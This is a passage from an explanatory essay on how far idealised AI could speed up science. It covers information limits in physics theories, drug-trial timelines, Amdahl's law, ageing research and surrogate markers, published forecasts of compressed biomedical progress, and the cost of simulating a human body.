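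A defender of Newton could still add a special correction for Mercury. This would take only about six bits to specify the correction's value, plus the bits needed to describe the correction itself. This is one reason Farmer gives more weight to a successful prediction than to an explanation of a known result. Rivals can easily adjust a theory to fit a known result, but they can't adjust it to fit the bending of starlight before anyone has measured it.

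More video would add little, because averaging 100 times as many independent measurements makes the result only ten times as precise, a gain of 3.3 bits. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim can point to other clues in the picture, since apples, grass and light all depend on deeper laws. titotal replies that an ordinary camera records only three broad bands of colour, and that the mass, density and internal structure of the grass are unknown. The pictures in titotal's post were also computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

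The dispute depends partly on what counts as considering a hypothesis. A reasoner that lists every short program would include general relativity before seeing any frames. titotal does not count this as a deduction, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. titotal's case is stronger against any claim that the frames give a reason to believe the theory. But titotal accepts that an AI using the same experiments could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did.

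String theory raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. By a common estimate that 虎嗅网 cites, it allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ universes, and picking out one of them takes about 1,660 bits of information. Particle physics and cosmology have around 30 measured constants, most of them known to only a few digits. Together they provide very roughly 300 bits. If the predictions of the possible universes were spread evenly, about 10⁴¹⁰ of them would still fit the measurements. Finding even one may be hard, since Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed in 2006 that, in a simplified model, searching for a universe with as little vacuum energy as ours is NP-complete.

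## Medicine and ageing: research limited by the time bodies take

Physicists waiting for a rare event can often shorten the wait by building a larger detector. Medical researchers can sometimes do the same by recruiting more patients, but a larger group does not make anyone's disease develop faster. Doctors have to follow patients for ten years to check directly that a drug protects the heart for that long. Many medical questions are slow to answer for this reason, although the time bodies take accounts for only part of the delay in medical research.

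### Where the years go

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, then three phases of trials in people, then a review by a regulator. The software vendor IntuitionLabs estimates that the laboratory and animal tests take four to seven years. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, reports that clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. According to AJMC (2026), the median time from the first human test until insurers pay for the drug ranges from 8.9 years in Germany to 11.1 in France.

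| Stage | Typical length | Thinking | Administration | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 4 to 7 years | choosing a target, designing molecules | ordering materials, preparing applications | growing cells, dosing animals |
| Phase I: safety, a few dozen people | several months to a year | choosing doses | ethics approval, finding volunteers | dosing, watching for side effects |
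| Phase II: first signs of benefit, 100 to 300 patients | several months to 2 years | planning, analysis | hospital contracts, finding patients | waiting for patients to respond |
| Phase III: large comparison, often thousands of patients | 1 to 4 years | planning, analysis | hospital contracts, finding patients | waiting for enough recoveries, relapses or deaths |
| Regulator's review | 6 months to a year | checking the evidence | inspections, meetings | none |

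The clinical stages in the table add up to about eight years at most. Much of the remaining time passes in gaps between trials, while companies study results, raise money and decide whether to continue. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). An IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that finding patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 a year earlier.

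Better organisation could remove these delays, so they are not intrinsic time. The lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first human test to approval in two years and eight months. In March 2020, British researchers enrolled the first patient in RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments, nine days after drafting the plan. By mid-June they had shown that a cheap steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They counted deaths within 28 days of each patient joining, so the intrinsic time was four weeks.

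### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any task. If *s* is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*.

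Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including seven years of dosing and follow-up. Doing everything else ten times faster would cut the other five years to six months and the total to 7.5 years, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If thinking and administration took no time at all, development would still take seven years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. The idealised AI would therefore do little better than one that worked ten times faster, unless it also found a way to shorten dosing and follow-up. If it could cut them to two years, the maximum speed-up would be six times.

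The Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design about two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so designing it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. But the design relied on decades of earlier research, and better reasoners might have finished much of that research sooner. Amdahl's law limits how fast one drug can get through testing, but not how early someone could have had the idea for it.

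### Many trials at once

With enough money and patients, an AI could run a thousand drug trials at the same time. Medicine would then get up to a thousand times as many results, but each trial would take as long as before.

Running trials at the same time can still bring the first success forward. Suppose each candidate drug for a disease has a 10% chance of working. Testing candidates one after another, at seven years each, would take 70 years on average to produce a success. Testing 22 at once would give a 90% chance of at least one success within seven years. If better design raised each candidate's chance to 50%, testing four at once would be enough to exceed that 90% chance. The IQVIA Institute reports higher success rates for AI-driven drug programmes, though the evidence is still early.

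Drug trials can't always run in parallel. Each trial needs its own patients, and a rare disease may not have enough of them. If researchers can design a second drug only after learning why the first one failed, the two trials also have to run in sequence.

### How long it takes to test a drug against ageing

Ageing is the slowest of these problems to study, because the outcome that matters most is how long people live. Laboratory worms live for about three weeks and fruit flies for two or three months, so researchers can test many treatments on them in a year. Mice live for two to three years. In 2009, three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 600 days old, in late middle age. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

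Experiments on ageing in monkeys take decades. In the late 1980s, two American groups began to test whether eating less lengthens the lives of rhesus monkeys, which often live for more than 25 years in captivity. One group reported a benefit in 2009, and the other found no improvement in survival in 2012. In 2017 the two groups jointly concluded that differences in the monkeys' diets and in the ages at which they began eating less explained much of the difference in results. A similar experiment on people, starting in young adulthood, would continue after the scientists who began it had retired.

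Recruiting old people is much quicker. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth. By a standard formula, the number of deaths a trial must observe is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year, so a trial would need to follow roughly 7,300 of them for two years, or 14,000 for one year. Doubling the number of participants halves the time needed, as in the search for proton decay.

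That works only if the drug starts to help 80-year-olds soon after they take it. If it has to prevent damage that begins at age 40, a trial would need at least about 40 years to measure the full benefit, however many people took part.

### Biological clocks and surrogate markers

Doctors often avoid such waits by using a *surrogate marker*, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The amount of virus in the blood works well for HIV drugs. Once trials had linked falls in this amount to longer survival, companies could test new drugs in months.

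The best-known candidates for ageing are *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath published one that uses 353 sites on the genome and is typically off by less than four years. Accuracy in estimating age is not quite what a drug trial needs, because a clock that always gave a person's exact age would add nothing to their date of birth, and no drug could change its reading. Later clocks therefore try to predict illness and death, or how fast a person is ageing.

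These clocks can give different results. In an American trial called CALERIE, healthy adults ate about 12% fewer calories for two years. A 2023 analysis of stored blood from the trial found that the pace of ageing had slowed by 2–3% according to one clock, while two others showed no significant change. Researchers would have to follow the participants for decades to find out which was right.

A marker can also predict an outcome well and still mislead doctors about a treatment. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, including encainide and flecainide. A trial then compared these two drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, the drugs had more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among the 755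 patients taking them and 26 among the 743 on the placebo.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a marker is a valid surrogate for an outcome only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Only studies that measure both the marker and the outcome can show this. The first treatment for ageing will therefore need a long trial, or a short one in very old people, before an ageing clock can stand in for survival. Later treatments that work in the same way could then be tested faster, but the clock might not predict how a drug with a different mechanism affects survival.

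Old samples and records can replace some of the waiting. Researchers can measure a new marker in blood frozen thirty years ago and compare it with what happened to the donors. They can also study people who inherited a genetic variant that acts like a drug, since these people have in effect been taking it since birth. In 2006, researchers reported that some people with inactive copies of the gene *PCSK9* had 28% less "bad" cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than others. This was strong evidence that blocking the gene's product would help, years before the first drugs that do so reached the market. An AI that reasons well enough might find many more such natural experiments in existing records.

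With a weak marker, the same reasoner's more powerful search would also find more compounds that change the marker without slowing ageing. Suppose one compound in a million slows ageing, while one in a thousand only lowers the clock's reading. A search for compounds that lower the reading would then find about a thousand false hits for every real one. Repeating the measurement would not remove the false hits, because those compounds really do lower the reading.

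### An estimate of the speed-up

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up existing research methods. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, then asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the largest ones were plausible for projects they had led.

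Some reported speed-ups were below threefold, which suggested about a twofold gain from current AI. Others were far larger. One system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, a task that takes people 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person working by hand. From results like these, Hebenstreit and colleagues put the potential speed-up from advanced future systems at 100-fold for thinking and 25-fold for laboratory work.

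They then applied a version of Amdahl's law to a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and 3 months of biology that it cannot. At the highest speed-ups, the project would take

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months,

which is ten times faster. Biology would grow from a twelfth of the project to five sixths of it. The result depends heavily on the assumed three months. If all 12 months of laboratory work were fixed, the same AI would make the project only about three times faster.

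All seven surveyed researchers who answered the question thought that 100-fold was too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought 25-fold was too high for carrying them out. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval, writing and publication, where much of the time is idle and could be removed. In one study, peer review took about 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round.

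The researchers also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. Hebenstreit and colleagues did not formally rank the limits, but the survey responses show how many researchers considered each one major or crucial.

| Limit | Rated major or crucial |
|---|---|
| How quickly scientists absorb new tools and results | 6 of 8 |
| Human ethical judgement | 5 of 8 |
| Biological and physical time; input data; human accountability; institutional adaptation | 4 of 8 each |
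| Human strategic direction; safety and security; managing large volumes of data | 3 of 8 each |
| Testing results by experiment | 3 of 7 |
| Coordination between the parties involved | 2 of 8 |
| Equipment and other resources | 2 of 7 |

Eight people are too few for small differences to mean much. Opinions were especially divided on biological time, which three people called crucial and one called insignificant. This split probably reflects their projects. One researcher had to take blood from 200 people and another was studying a treatment's effect after three months, whereas experiments on cells may take only days.

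Most of the highest-rated limits concern people and institutions, so they would slow a real AI but do not restrict what the idealised AI could achieve. Biological time and missing data would affect both. Hebenstreit and colleagues also left out replacing experiments with simulations, which could reduce the fixed part.

### When thinking is no longer scarce

DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (October 2026) assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at almost all scientific work on a computer, and asks what would still limit science. It lists four things: choosing which questions deserve resources, access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

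DeBardeleben accepts the objection that a capable AI would also be better at choosing questions and assessing evidence, but argues that reasoning cannot supply some inputs. No model has access to a measurement that nobody has made, and public authority has to come from an institution.

In a hypothetical search for a heat-resistant material, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations narrow them to 40, and the laboratory chooses six to make. The laboratory's instrument has time for only two, so the other four must wait. In medicine, the number of willing patients imposes a similar limit, and recruiting more patients is harder than expanding a laboratory.

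DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and concludes that national laboratories, with their unusual equipment and data, will become more valuable. The paper also contains no estimate of how severe each shortage would be. Its main point still holds, because each available experiment does become more valuable when ideas are easy to produce. More equipment could ease many of these shortages, but it would not shorten a forty-year follow-up.

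### Forecasts of compressed progress

The most optimistic forecasters accept that experiments take time, but they expect better thinking to make up for more of the delay than cautious forecasters do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely once AI matches human researchers. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give no figure but argue that the need for experiments is a much weaker limit than it seems.

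| Position | Expected speed-up | How it deals with slow experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | about 10 times, in biology and medicine | many run at once, and effective drugs need only about a year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 times or more, across all technology | faster fields make up for slower ones |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | no figure | better reasoners need fewer tests and find faster ones |
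| Hebenstreit and colleagues | 2 times now, up to 10 in their example | biological time stays fixed |

Amodei bases his case on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that talent limits such discoveries more than experiment time does, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

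Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Trials do need fewer deaths to detect a stronger effect, about 65 for a drug that halves the death rate compared with about 630 for one that cuts it by a fifth. But a strong effect may still take years to appear. Covid-19 vaccine trials gave clear answers within months because people were catching the disease every day. A trial of a drug that prevents dementia forty years later would take much longer.

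The forecast depends on how long each round of testing takes. If each round takes ten years, 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress contains five to ten successive rounds. Fitting them into 5 to 10 years requires rounds of about one year, which is the time Amodei allows for an effective drug. Rounds that short seem possible for infections and many cancers. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that progress at this rate would require much faster experiments and better data.

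The forecast looks weakest for ageing, where Amodei suggests that human lifespan could double to 150 years. Nobody could confirm within a decade that people will live to 150, because even a 110-year-old would need another forty years to reach that age. A trial in the very old might quickly show whether a treatment works, since roughly a third of hundred-year-olds die within a year. Amodei guesses that researchers most need reliable markers of ageing, which have to go through the validation described above.

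MacAskill and Moorhouse rely much less on medicine. They expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science, and argue that the average across fields could still reach a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none. This may well be true, but patients would still be waiting for cures in that case.

Their model also assumes that thinking can partly replace physical work. They combine thinking *C* with physical labour and equipment *P* as

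research effort = *C*⁰·⁷ × *P*⁰·³.

With *P* unchanged, a thousand times as much thinking gives about 126 times as much research effort, and further thinking can increase that effort without limit. In the 12-year drug example, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of only 1.7 times from the same increase in thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which extra researchers eventually spend most of their time waiting for experiments that must run in sequence. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. They admit that "the case no longer seems clear", since they need a factor of ten.

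Yudkowsky and Soares explain Amdahl's law with a shopping trip. If a three-hour trip includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, most of which is spent choosing groceries. They then list ways around the limit. A better reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one. It may also build something that will work whichever theory turns out to be true.

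Medicine has examples of most of these. Existing data contained an answer about the *PCSK9* gene, measuring HIV levels is a quicker test, and RECOVERY compared several treatments in one trial. The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite because it finished two years early, is less relevant. Better machines removed its bottleneck, which was reading DNA, but no machine can make a patient's arteries age faster.

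Designing something that works whichever theory is correct is also harder in medicine than in engineering. A satellite can carry two clocks, one for each theory, but a patient who takes ten drugs in the hope that one works also gets the side effects of all ten. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when researchers are waiting because they chose a slow test, and weakest when they need to know what happens after forty years.

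### Turning waiting into computation

Simulation could in principle answer even that question, by replacing a long wait with a difficult computation. AlphaFold has done something similar for protein structures. The amount of computation needed to simulate a person depends enormously on the level of detail.

Suppose a computer simulates every atom in one person taking one drug, over forty years. Protein simulations usually advance about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, because atoms vibrate so fast. Forty years contain 6 × 10²³ such steps, and a person contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. At 10,000 operations per atom per step, the simulation needs about 4 × 10⁵⁵ operations. If each operation erases ten bits at the Landauer limit, the simulation would use all the power of a Type II civilisation for about 400 years.

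Time is an even worse problem, because each step depends on the one before. Each step simulates about two femtoseconds, and the fastest specialised machines take about a microsecond to compute one for a single protein in water. Even at that rate, simulating forty years of life atom by atom would take 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. To keep up with a real body, the machine would have to finish each step in two femtoseconds, during which light travels less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

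Less detailed models could be much faster. The table compares three, using rough assumptions about the work in each step.

| What the model tracks | Length of a step | Operations for 40 years | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every atom | 2 femtoseconds | 4 × 10⁵⁵ | 20 billion years, at a microsecond per step |
| Each of 30 trillion cells, at a million operations per step | 1 minute | 6 × 10²⁶ | about 10 days in a 100-megawatt data centre |
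| 20 organs, at 100 operations per step | 1 minute | 4 × 10¹⁰ | under a minute on a laptop |

Organ-level models already work for some questions. *Pharmacokinetic* models calculate how a drug's concentration changes as the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down the drug. Regulators accept them as evidence on some questions about doses and how one drug affects the level of another, which can make a separate trial unnecessary. The models work because researchers have measured blood flow, organ sizes and the relevant enzymes, and the process is fairly simple. Predictions of how tightly a drug binds to its target, or whether it disturbs the heart's rhythm, are also promising, since the relevant events take at most seconds.

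The cell-level model would be the most useful for ageing, and today's computers could run it, but researchers lack the rules for how each type of cell changes over the years and affects its neighbours. DeBardeleben notes that even a good simulation depends on measurements, both to set its parameters and to show where its results can be trusted. The idealised AI might work out many of the rules from short experiments on cells and animals.

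Researchers could test such a model without a new forty-year study by giving it medical records from the 1980s and comparing its predictions with what happened to those patients. This would measure how well it predicts ordinary ageing and the effects of drugs that people took at the time. For a drug with a new mechanism, the model's forty-year prediction would be an extrapolation until some patients had taken it for that long.
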